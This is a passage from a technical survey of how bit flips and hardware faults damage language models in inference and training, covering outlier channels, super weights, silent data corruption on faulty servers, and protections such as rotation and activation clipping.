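The model stores $Q^{\top}W$ in place of $W$ and rotates the activations as it runs. The basic step replaces two values $a$ and $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, so a 6 beside a 0 becomes two values of 4.2. Repeating the step over larger and larger groups spreads the outlier further. In OPT-125M, it spreads across 512 coordinates with about $6/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.27$ in each, close to the size of an ordinary channel, so a flipped weight has no large activation to multiply.

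Liu and Chen ran 1,000 random trials on each of four other models, with and without the rotation, at the same bit error rate as before:

| Model | Flips per trial | Failed trials, original | Worst perplexity, original | Worst perplexity, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 | 6.4 |
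| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 | 8.4 |

No rotated model failed. For three of the models this is weak evidence that rotation helped, because an unchanged model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of completing another 1,000 without a failure. The fall from 34 failures to none in Qwen2.5-7B is far too large to be due to chance. The low worst-case perplexities also suggest that rotation removed the rare bad trials in all four models. The test did not include OPT-125M, the model in which Liu and Chen first traced the mechanism.

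Two controls test whether the method works by spreading the outlier channels. A plain rotation, which ignores how large each channel is, did just as well in the random trials. That fits the explanation, since mixing all the channels also spreads the outliers. The other control used the same amount of mixing but assigned the deepest mixing to random channels instead of the largest ones. After 100 flips chosen to do the most damage, perplexity in Llama-2-7B was 5.31 with the original assignment and 181,000 with the random one. The original assignment did better in all 12 combinations of model and setting. The two versions do the same arithmetic and differ only in which channels they spread, so this control is the best evidence that the outlier channels cause the damage.

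Rotation also increased the number of chosen flips needed to raise a model's perplexity above 100. Without rotation, all eight models exceeded 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M exceeded it at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th, and the other six were still below it after 100 flips.

The rotation has fairly low overhead. On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, it added 0.1–0.6% to storage, 5.2–14.1% to prefill time and 0.5–9.8% to decode time, depending on the model.

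The rotation's main limit is that Liu and Chen tested it only against flips in the INT8 weights of linear layers. They left the embeddings, the normalisation factors, the step sizes of the integer format and the rotation's own stored settings intact. One step size scales a whole row of weights, so an error there could do more harm than an error in any single weight. The same rotation can't protect the normalisation factors, because each factor belongs to one coordinate and rotation mixes the coordinates. It also doesn't address wrong activations, and it would probably help little with FP16 weights, whose worst errors do damage even at ordinary activations.

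### Massive activations and super weights

Large values are also essential to normal operation, so a fault can do harm by removing one. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. Llama-2-7B has at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 in a short text's hidden state. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break.

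Setting those four values to zero in one layer raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Replacing the four with their averages over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model uses them as constants across prompts. Much of the attention from later tokens goes to the tokens where these values occur.

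Massive activations are not the same as outlier channels. A massive activation is one value at one token, while an outlier channel is large at many tokens. Llama-2-7B has ten outlier channels by a standard definition, and none of them is one of the two coordinates with massive activations. The channel behind Liu and Chen's single point of failure in that model isn't one of those two either. (Their ranking uses each channel's peak, so it does not show at how many tokens the channel is large.)

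In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced the massive activation in Llama-7B, an older model, to one weight in the down projection of an early block. They called it a super weight and compared the effects of zeroing it and zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
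| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

The super weight works through the same product $x\,W$ as before. The gate and up projections together produce one unusually large number, the super weight multiplies it into an even larger one, and the residual connections carry the result to the end of the model. Removing the weight cut this massive activation by 75%. Restoring the activation recovered only about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in some other way, perhaps by affecting the same coordinate of other tokens.

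Without its super weight, the model's predictions shifted towards common function words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found no more than six super weights in any model.

Some bit flips have nearly the same effect as setting a weight to zero. In BF16, flipping any one of five exponent bits shrinks a weight of 0.8 at least sixteenfold. These flips look harmless by the usual measure because they make the number smaller.

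Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions in five models for which Yu and colleagues had published super weights. In all five, perplexity rose from 7–14 to at least 3,543. In Mistral-7B, deleting a single weight made perplexity infinite and cut accuracy on ARC-Easy from 80.3% to 25.6%, roughly chance.

Subramanian and colleagues instead deleted the two largest down-projection weights in five other models, with no effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet only OLMo-1B collapsed. Size alone therefore does not make a weight critical. The five models may still have critical weights that selecting by size missed.

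The dangerous positions do not seem to depend on the prompt. The same nine weights of OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes in each of 1,000 text samples. Position also mattered when Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 weights and froze the rest. Training weights at the critical positions lowered ARC-Easy accuracy from 60.65% to 26.30%, but training randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised it to 64.18%. They ran the random-position experiment only once.

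Later work suggests why so few numbers matter. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations arise in the normalisation and feed-forward half of a single layer, then pass to later layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one coordinate of that feed-forward network's input controls whether they appear. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the network's output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of the down projection. Nothing else in the model produces these activations, so nothing can compensate for a fault on this path. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar concentration in mixture-of-experts models, where a very small set of experts plays a pivotal role in the forward pass, though a random fault would rarely hit one of them.

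Massive activations may also make a model more robust to small changes in its input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that the rise of massive activations during the training of language models closely tracks accuracy under deliberate perturbations of the token embeddings. They argue that massive activations push the hidden states away from the points where the network's nonlinear functions change behaviour. A model can have this robustness and still be fragile to weight faults, because a small change to the input barely affects a value that is nearly constant across inputs, while a change to the weight that creates the value affects every input.

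### What searches for the worst bit found

Galil and colleagues showed that one chosen bit flip can ruin a reasoning model. Researchers later tested whether the flip has to produce an abnormal weight. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) allowed only flips that kept the weight between the smallest and largest normal weights of its layer. In all seven models they tested, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, one such flip in BF16 reduced MMLU accuracy from 53–77% to 0%.

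An accuracy of zero is below chance, probably because the models no longer gave valid answer options and Guo and colleagues counted only exact matches. They used 100 questions per test and reported the best of three runs, which favours large effects, but sampling error does not explain a fall from 70% to zero.

The bit flips that Guo and colleagues chose using MMLU also cut accuracy on SST-2 and GSM8K to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell less, from 79% to 32% in Llama and from 83% to 41% in Qwen.

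The searches found between 8 and 53 critical bits per model, any one of which could push MMLU accuracy below chance. Each search evaluated only about 100 candidates, so the true numbers may be much higher. Model size did not predict the number of critical bits, since Qwen3-1.7B had 53, Qwen2.5-7B had 8 and Qwen3-14B had 40. Llama 3.1 8B had 52, although Subramanian and colleagues had deleted its largest weights without effect.

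Many of the critical bits in Llama 3.1 8B were in the down projection of one early block, where super weights also tend to be. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, they still found 18 critical bits, mostly in the down projection of the neighbouring block. In Gemma3-12B, the critical bits clustered in the middle blocks instead.

Integer weights gave some protection, but a single flip in an INT8 weight was still enough to ruin the model in 11 of 14 tests. Gemma3-12B needed five flips on MMLU and seven on SST-2. However, the 8-bit format that Guo and colleagues used leaves biases and normalisation factors in floating point, and when they allowed flips there too, one was enough for Gemma3-12B on both tasks. Liu and Chen's rotation does not protect these floating-point values.

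In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested candidate bits one at a time instead of reporting only the most damaging one. For each model, they took 64 candidates from each of five search methods, 320 in total with possible overlaps, and stored the affected matrix in INT8.

| Candidates out of 320 that caused | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
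|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of 1,000 or more | 69 | 58 | 3 |
| Loss of at least half the MMLU accuracy | 2 | 120 | 3 |
| The same output for more than half the questions | 77 | 56 | 5 |

Most of the bits that a search had singled out still did not ruin the model, and the damage also depended on the measure. With one search method, 61 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B pushed perplexity past 1,000, but only one halved the MMLU score. When Wang and colleagues applied the same 64 flips to three models that answer questions about images and use Llama-2-7B as their language component, each flip cut accuracy on open-ended questions by at least half. Multiple choice can hide the damage, because a model that can no longer write sensible text may still rank four given options correctly. Similarly, OLMo-7B without its super weights kept 60.5% accuracy on ARC-Easy at a perplexity of 42,024.

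The repeated outputs were often a line break, a blank or the letter "A". In one group of 18 bit flips in Llama-2-7B that made a single output dominate, 16 made the model usually answer "A", and at least 14 reduced accuracy by less than a tenth. These faults would barely show up in a test that reports only accuracy.

The repetition plausibly occurs because a wrong weight that multiplies a nearly constant activation adds nearly the same error for every prompt, which pushes the logits in the same direction each time. A larger error could strengthen this effect by dominating the input to the last normalisation. Wang and colleagues measured outputs but not activations, so they could not check either mechanism.

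They suggest that Gemma-2 is less vulnerable because its activation outliers differ, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that Gemma-2 also normalises the outputs of the attention and feed-forward halves of each block before adding them to the residual stream, so a wrong weight inside the block can't add an oversized vector to the stream. Gemma3 does the same, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that Gemma3-12B needed five flips when they left its normalisation factors alone.

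### How often chance hits such a bit

A search shows that a dangerous bit exists, but not how likely a random fault is to hit it. The random trials of Liu and Chen allow a rough estimate. By the same reasoning as for the error-rate sweeps, a model with $n$ bits that are each fatal alone fails in a share $1 - e^{-pn}$ of trials at a bit error rate of $p$. Solving for $n$ with $p = 3 \times 10^{-4}$ gives the following:

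| Model | Exposed bits | Failed trials | Implied fatal bits | Odds that one random flip is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.68 billion | 26 of 500 | about 180 | 1 in 4 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.9 billion | 2 of 1,000 | about 7 | 1 in 400 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 billion | 1 of 1,000 | about 3 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Llama-2-7B | 52 billion | 1 of 1,000 | about 3 | 1 in 16 billion |
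| Qwen2.5-7B | 52 billion | 34 of 1,000 | about 115 | 1 in 450 million |

Several of these estimates rest on one or two failures and could easily be wrong by a factor of five. They also assume that one bit caused each collapse, which Liu and Chen confirmed only for selected trials. Millions of other bits were also flipped each time, and some of the "fatal" bits may be harmless without those flips.

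A random scan can miss a damaging bit that a search finds. In Llama-2-7B, the single flip that Liu and Chen verified raises perplexity to 21,800, but the worst of their 1,000 random trials reached only 934. At this error rate, any given bit has a 74% chance of never flipping in 1,000 trials, so the trials probably never flipped the verified bit.

Wang and colleagues found at least 61 bit flips in Llama-2-7B that each pushed its perplexity past 1,000, which seems to conflict with the estimate of three fatal bits. With that many fatal bits, about 18 of the 1,000 random trials should have failed instead of one. The likely reason is that the two studies used different integer formats. Wang and colleagues used one step size for a whole matrix, so the largest weight in the matrix determines how far a flip moves any other weight. Liu and Chen used a separate step size for each output coordinate,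 which keeps most flips smaller. The number of fatal bits therefore depends on the storage format as well as the model.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 chosen bits in compressed Qwen and DeepSeek models with 15 random ones. Accuracy averaged 5.2% for the most damaging group of chosen bits and 57.3% for the random bits. The gap confirms that the chosen bits are unusual, but the random sample is far too small to show how rare fatal bits are. If only one bit in several million is fatal, a sample of 15 will almost never contain one.

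For floating-point weights, the rare in-range bits add almost nothing to the risk from random flips. In Qwen2.5-7B, about one in 16 random flips in BF16 weights probably distorts the answer, compared with one in 450 million in the INT8 version. The two figures measure failure differently, but they suggest that a random flip is millions of times more likely to ruin the output in a BF16 weight. In-range bits matter mainly when an attacker can choose which bit to flip, and in integer models, where almost no other single weight flip can cause collapse.

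## Faults on real and simulated chips, and in training

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that change a number in software. A real fault starts in a circuit, and the rest of the chip may block the error, copy it into many numbers or crash the program. Software injection could overstate the harm because it skips the hardware's masking, or understate it by corrupting one number where a broken circuit would corrupt thousands.

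### Broken circuits in simulation

Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate and held one signal at a time to 0 or 1, a standard way to model permanent damage. The simulated chip ran 63 small programs, mostly additions and matrix products on test data, but no language models. About 25,000 combinations of program and fault silently produced a wrong result, and another 28,000 hung the program or triggered a hardware alarm.

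Of the 600 million wrong values in those runs, 50.7% were zero, 48.3% were ordinary numbers with flipped bits, and 1% were infinity or NaN. Flips were most common in the lowest mantissa bits and rarest in the exponent, which has simpler circuits. Software campaigns that pick bits uniformly therefore flip the top exponent bit of a 16-bit number too often, and those flips caused most of the damage in those campaigns.

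But a broken circuit corrupts many more values, so a rare flip is more likely to occur. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one streaming multiprocessor (one of the GPU's processor blocks). Each fault in the arithmetic units corrupted fewer values, but these units fill most of the chip and so account for most of the faults.

The zeros mostly come from control faults that disable a computation, leaving the output memory with the zeros it held at the start. In a running model, that memory would more likely hold values from an earlier computation, so zeros may be less common. When part of a down projection's output does become zero, the block adds only part of its update to the residual stream. This resembles Lad and colleagues' experiments, where deleting blocks in the middle of a network did little harm.

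*LLM-PRISM* simulated NVIDIA's H100 GPU and found more than 6,000 error patterns, each from one stuck bit. Their shapes depended on which component was faulty. A fault in a tensor core, the unit that multiplies small matrices, corrupted 3 × 3 patches, with the same bit wrong in every entry. A fault in a multiply-add unit left most results correct but produced a few scattered, very large errors. A fault in a cache line corrupted a whole row.

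As with single errors, a corrupted row of activations ruins one token, while a corrupted row of weights affects every token. Software fault-injection tests that change one entry per run don't cover either case.

### Bit flips in GPU instructions

Flipping bits while a real GPU runs the model simulates hardware faults more faithfully than changing tensors. Chai and colleagues did this on an NVIDIA A100 with two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. They used NVBitFI, a tool that intercepts machine instructions and flips a bit in a register, the small store that holds an instruction's inputs or result. Registers also hold memory addresses, which tensor-level experiments never touch.

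One flip caused a crash or a wrong output in roughly 15–30% of runs, depending on the model, and eight flips did so in more than 75%. Crashes and hangs made up a large share of these failures, and most of them as the number of flips grew. More than 90% of the crashes and hangs came from illegal memory accesses. Crashes and hangs interrupt a service but do not give anyone a wrong answer.

Silent errors were much rarer. Chai and colleagues injected 3,000 flips into each model and report 200 silent errors, without saying whether that is the total for all six models. If it is, the rate is 1.1%. Their separate test of bit positions supports that reading. Flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit register, the top exponent bit, gave a silent error in 23–24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, while the other positions mostly stayed below 1%. If those other positions average 0.5%, a random bit gives about

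$$\frac{24\% + 31 \times 0.5\%}{32} \approx 1.2\%.$$

The dominance of the top exponent bit in software campaigns therefore also holds for flips inside a real GPU's instructions.

Of the 200 silent errors, 178 were wrong numbers. In one, a flip multiplied 0.2 by about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The other 22 were wrong addresses. For example, the GPU computed a number correctly but stored it in the wrong place. Chai and colleagues did not count how many output elements each flip corrupted. That count must vary widely, since a flipped operand of one addition changes one result, while a flipped address can misplace a whole block of data.

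GPT-2 was slightly more resilient than the much larger Qwen3-1.7B. Chai and colleagues argue that GPT-2's LayerNorm suppresses large deviations better than Qwen3's RMSNorm because it subtracts the mean. But subtracting the mean barely changes a single huge value. If one coordinate out of 768 holds an error $e$ and the rest are small, the mean is only about $e/768$. Some other difference between the models probably explains the gap in resilience.

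### Bit flips inside a matrix-multiplying array

Many AI accelerators multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of multiply-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours at every clock tick. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulates faults in such an array without simulating the whole chip. It runs the model in ordinary software, but sends one small tile of one matrix product to a register-level simulation of an 8 × 8 array, where it flips one bit. This takes on average 6% longer than injecting the fault entirely in software.

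In this design, each unit adds up one element of the 8 × 8 result, while the weights move along the rows from left to right. A flip in a unit's running sum corrupts one element. If a flip hits a weight as it passes through a unit, that unit and every unit to its right use the wrong weight, which can corrupt up to eight elements. A control signal tells units to pass their sums downwards. A flip that turns this signal on at the wrong moment corrupts the elements in the unit it hits and every unit below it, again up to eight.

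Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into eight image classifiers without attention and two vision transformers, DeiT-T and DeiT-S, all in 8-bit precision. They counted a fault as critical if it changed the model's top label. For comparison, they flipped bits directly in software.

| Model | Critical faults, software flips | Critical faults, flips in the array |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% |
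| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.02% | 0.85% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| Average of all ten models | 2.98% | 0.55% |

Software injection overstated the risk for the transformers by a factor of about 11, compared with 1.6 to 5.5 for the other classifiers. It made transformers look several times as fragile as any of the other models, but in the array they were about as fragile as MobileNetV2. At least for 8-bit image models, much of the apparent fragility of transformers may therefore come from how researchers inject the faults.

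Tonetto and colleagues attribute the general gap to masking inside the array. For example, a wrong weight has no effect when the activation it multiplies is zero. They do not explain why the gap is so much larger for transformers. The experiment is also weak evidence about long answers, because an image classifier makes one decision per input while a language model makes hundreds.

Neutron beam tests come closest to reproducing natural faults. Researchers place a working chip in the beam, which greatly increases the rate of particle strikes, and compare the chip's outputs with correct ones. The faults are real, but the researchers cannot see where each one started. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies this approach to neural networks. Roquet and colleagues (2024) evaluated large vision transformers on two NVIDIA GPU architectures. Published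 beam tests of language models are hard to find, so estimates of how often natural particle strikes corrupt their answers still come from simulations and fault injection.

### Servers known to be faulty

Another way to study real faults is to use hardware that is already broken. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they silently produced wrong results. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. The software ran every operation in a fixed order, so two healthy servers gave identical results and any difference came from faulty hardware.

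In the first experiment, they trained a 16-layer model in BF16 for 4,500 steps and compared the faulty server's output with the correct output for every attention and feed-forward module. After each comparison, they replaced that server's output with the correct one so that errors could not accumulate from module to module. The relative error in the table is the average over the wrong elements at the worst moment of the run. The gradient column comes from a second experiment, described below.

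| Server | Share of attention outputs wrong | Share of feed-forward outputs wrong | Worst relative error, attention | Worst gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $2.9 \times 10^{-2}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 318 | 5.1% |
| 10 | $4.8 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,120 | 1.0% |
| 1 | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 99 | 3.7% |
| 7 | $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 43 | 0.8% |
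| 6 | $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 14 | $6.5 \times 10^{-11}$ | none | 1.1 | 3.7% |

The error rates of these six servers span almost nine orders of magnitude. Of the other nine servers, three also made errors in the forward pass, three made them only in the backward pass (the part of training that computes gradients), and three made none in this experiment. Errors came in bursts. Servers 7 and 14 made none for most of the run, while servers 10 and 11 were worst in the first few steps, probably because the load on the hardware was highest then.

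On every server with forward errors, attention outputs were wrong more often than feed-forward outputs, usually by a factor of 5 to 160. Ma and colleagues do not explain this, but one plausible reason is that attention spreads an error to later tokens, so the same number of faults corrupts many more attention outputs.

Ma and colleagues found no general trend across layers, though server 10 was a partial exception. Its share of wrong attention outputs rose from zero in the first layer to 0.09% in the second and about 0.7% from the ninth layer onwards. The accumulation of errors across layers seen in other experiments can't explain this rise, because every module started from corrected inputs. Server 6 made nearly all its attention errors in two of the 16 layers, but it made so few that this may be chance.

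A value that a fault replaces with zero has a relative error of exactly 1. The feed-forward outputs on server 6 have this error, which may reflect the kind of zeroing that Tung and colleagues simulated. Very large relative errors may instead occur because the correct values are close to zero. On server 9, the worst relative error in a backward pass was almost $10^{13}$, but the worst gradient error was 1.7%.

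### From wrong outputs to gradients and loss

A gradient gives, for each weight, how much the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) would change if that weight changed slightly. In the second experiment, Ma and colleagues trained a 32-layer model the size of Llama 3 8B. They compared the healthy and faulty servers' gradients after each step, then copied the healthy server's weights to the faulty one. The largest gradient error in any step was 5.1% of the correct gradient's length.

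That is small for a server where 2.9% of attention outputs were wrong. Averaging probably helps, because each step combined 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about a million tokens. A computation fault that ruins one token, however badly, affects only about a millionth of the data.

With weight correction turned off, the loss on every faulty server stayed nearly identical to the healthy server's for all 2,500 steps. The weights still drifted from the healthy server's, at similar rates on most servers despite enormous differences in error rate. On server 13, they stayed identical until step 450 and then diverged as quickly as elsewhere. A single error seems to be enough to change the course of training, which then amplifies the difference. The distance between the weights is therefore a poor measure of harm.

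Accuracy collapsed only during fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice datasets on each of the 15 servers, for 90 runs in all. Two runs ended with an accuracy of zero, both on server 6. One of them was on CosmosQA, a reading test on which the healthy server's model scored 90.79%. The loss in that run spiked too near the end for the model to recover. Earlier spikes on other servers faded, and those models ended at normal accuracy.

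Server 11 produced millions of times more wrong outputs than server 6, one of the least error-prone machines in the first experiment, yet it scored 90.61% on CosmosQA. The timing and position of an error can therefore matter more than how often errors occur.

In 28 of the 90 runs, the model gave the same answers as the one trained on the healthy server, so errors probably did not affect its training. In most of the other runs, answers differed about as much as they do when the training data is reordered. ScienceQA was an exception on server 9, where answers differed on 21.5% of questions, compared with 14.6% for reordered data, although accuracy was still slightly higher than on the healthy server.

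### What fifteen servers can show about frequency

These servers show what a faulty machine can do, but not how common faulty machines are, because Ma and colleagues chose servers that had failed tests and do not say how many passed. The sample also leaves out servers whose faults occur too rarely for the tests to catch.

Fifteen servers is a small sample, even of faulty machines. A sample that size has a 46% chance of missing a defect that affects one faulty server in 20. A fine-tuning run collapsed on one of the 15 servers, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 30% of faulty servers.

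Comparing every module's output also lowers the error rate, because it leaves the hardware partly idle and these faults depend on load. Server 14 almost never made errors when Ma and colleagues checked each module, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked only once per step. The error rates in the table are therefore probably too low for a server under full load.

Estimating how often silent data corruption occurs requires data from whole fleets. Meta attributed six interruptions of its 54-day Llama 3 training run to it, which is about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or one per GPU every 400 years. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected its Gemini training every week or two. Both figures count only the events that someone noticed, and many probably go unnoticed, since the pretraining loss looked normal on the faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied.

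A fleet study also has to be very large. A 2026 study by Lei and colleagues of silent corruption in training used 35 million GPU-hours, which at Meta's rate would contain only about ten noticed events.

### Why training differs from inference

A computation fault during inference can ruin only the current answer, but a microsecond fault during training can have a lasting effect because each step uses the gradient to update the weights. Unlike inference, training can also undo part of the damage, because later steps keep adjusting the weights to lower the loss.

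The balance depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In Adam, the most common one, each weight has a running average $m$ of its gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. With common settings,

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2,$$

and the weight moves by $-\eta\,m/\sqrt{v}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a fault makes one gradient entry enormous, with value $G$, then $m \approx 0.1\,G$ and $v \approx 0.001\,G^2$, so the size of the move is

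$$\eta\,\frac{0.1\,G}{\sqrt{0.001}\,G} \approx 3.2\,\eta$$

however large $G$ is. Because $m$ fades by 10% per step, the wrong push adds up to about $32\,\eta$ over the following steps. A normal step moves a weight by about $\eta$ at most, so the damage to one weight is limited.

The second effect lasts longer. The weight hardly moves while $v$ is too large, and $v$ fades by only 0.1% per step. If $G$ was 1,000 times the normal gradient, $v$ becomes about 1,000 times too large, the weight's steps become about 32 times too small, and $v$ takes roughly 7,000 steps to return to normal. If $v$ overflows to infinity, gradients no longer change the weight.

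Most training runs also clip the gradient. If its length exceeds a limit, usually 1, the software scales down all its entries by the same factor to bring the length back to the limit. If a fault sets one entry to a million in a gradient whose normal length is 2, clipping shrinks every correct entry about a millionfold, so that step's gradient has almost no effect on the other weights. RMSNorm similarly shrinks the correct coordinates of a token's vector when a fault makes one coordinate very large.

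If the gradient's length overflows to infinity while its entries are still finite, the shrinking factor becomes zero, and so does the gradient. The weights then move only because of the $m$ left from earlier steps. An infinite entry becomes NaN when the software multiplies it by zero.

### Injected faults during training

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested these effects on one GPU by training Llama-style models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters in BF16 and flipping bits in the input registers of matrix-multiply instructions. The fault came and went during the run, as it might in a worn circuit, unlike the constant fault of a stuck memory cell.

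Only exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flips of the three highest led to NaN, and flips of the next two raised the loss. Moving the fault to a different part of the GPU made no difference, which supports the common practice of choosing fault locations at random.

Faults in the backward pass did far more harm than faults in the forward pass. The gradient norm was normally about 2, and only backward faults raised it, to between 100 and $10^{19}$ and sometimes to infinity. Forward faults hardly affected the final loss unless they caused NaN. Faults in one forward matrix product, probably the one that computes the attention scores, produced scores between 3,000 and $3 \times 10^{20}$, which saturate softmax, but the model soon recovered.

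The number format helps explain why gradients are so vulnerable. In BF16, flipping exponent bit $j$ (counting from 0 at the lowest) from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by $2^{2^j}$. An activation of 0.5 has only two 0s among its exponent bits. A gradient entry of $10^{-8}$ has five, and flipping bit 4 multiplies it by 65,536. The result, about 0.0007, is still small but may be far larger than the entries around it. According to *TrainSDC*, this is why the damage from backward faults depended mainly on the size of the gradients and little on which module the fault hit.

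Altenbernd and colleagues varied how often a backward fault struck the 60-million-parameter model over 1,000 steps. Fault-free runs ended at a loss of 4.30.

| Share of steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| All | 7.38 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |

The model had no time to recover when every training step was faulty, but a single faulty step had no measurable effect. A fault lasting nine consecutive steps raised the final loss to 4.35. This is direct evidence that later steps repair the damage if enough of them are fault-free.

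Recovery still takes training time. In runs of 10,000 steps, Altenbernd and colleagues injected about 100 faults, each lasting one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. A fault-free run reaches the same loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. These figures are close to a worst case, because they chose the most sensitive matrix products, and bit positions that do a lot of damage without causing NaN.

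With gradient clipping, faults in one backward matrix product caused repeated loss spikes, but training continued. Without clipping, the same faults drove $v$ to infinity and training stalled.

The number of corrupted values also matters. TrainSDC trained two small models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, from random starting weights and injected its four-bit errors in nearly all 814 steps.

| | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
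|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in loss, 10 values per fault | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Rise in final loss, 10 values per fault | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Same top prediction as the fault-free model | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Loss, 100,000 values per fault | infinite or NaN | infinite or NaN |

Most of the spike faded in both models, but a rise of about 2% in perplexity remained, well above the variation between fault-free runs. For two other small models, the final losses of repeated fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005.

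*LLM-PRISM* replayed its simulated H100 error patterns in 7,664 training runs in FP16, BF16 and FP8. The models withstood infrequent faults, but faults in certain circuits and number formats made training diverge even at moderate rates. These results are better evidence that a single defective GPU can ruin a training run than results from random bit flips, because the error patterns come from a simulated chip.

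Large models train on thousands of GPUs, which average their gradients at every step. One GPU that produces an infinite or NaN gradient can therefore spoil the step for all of them. Altenbernd and colleagues point out this risk, but their experiments used one GPU and did not test it. Averaging should dilute moderate errors, however, since a wrong gradient from one of 1,000 GPUs makes up only a thousandth of the average.

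## Protection and training experiments as tests of the mechanism

Protection experiments can also test explanations. If oversized values cause most of the damage, a method that removes only those values should restore most of the lost accuracy. Liu and Chen tested an explanation this way for 8-bit weights by rotating outlier channels. Other methods provide evidence about floating-point errors, the sensitive matrix products and the KV cache, but their designers mainly wanted to make models reliable, so few of the experiments isolate a single cause.

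### Limiting values to their normal range

Clipping is the protection that adds the least overhead. Software records the smallest and largest values that a layer normally produces and replaces any later value outside this range with the nearest limit. Older methods found the limits by running the model on a fifth of a task's training data, which took up to 217.5 hours on an NVIDIA A100.

FT2, by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, sets its limits while the model generates each answer. As the model processes the prompt and produces its first token, FT2 records the smallest and largest output of each layer that its rule classifies as critical, then doubles these values to get the limits. For every later token, it clips outputs outside these limits and replaces NaNs with 0.

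The doubling matters because one prompt does not produce the full range of normal values. With undoubled limits, Qwen2-7B gave more wrong answers on GSM8K than it did with no protection. Limits taken from a different dataset also reduce accuracy, and they made OPT-6.7B lose 1.09% to 1.81% of its correct answers even without faults.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested seven models of 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters with more than 11 million computation faults, using only questions that the models answered correctly without faults. FT2 reduced wrong answers by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time. They also rebuilt three older clipping methods, each of which protects a different set of layers:

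| Method | Outputs it clips | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Nonlinear functions | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | Value and output projections | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | Output and down projections | 0.81% |
| FT2 | Value, output, up and down projections | 0.25% |

FT2's percentage reduction implies that about 3.5% of answers were wrong without protection. Clipping the two attention projections prevented only about a quarter of these errors, while clipping the output and down projections prevented about three-quarters. This supports the view that oversized numbers from the feed-forward half cause many of the errors.

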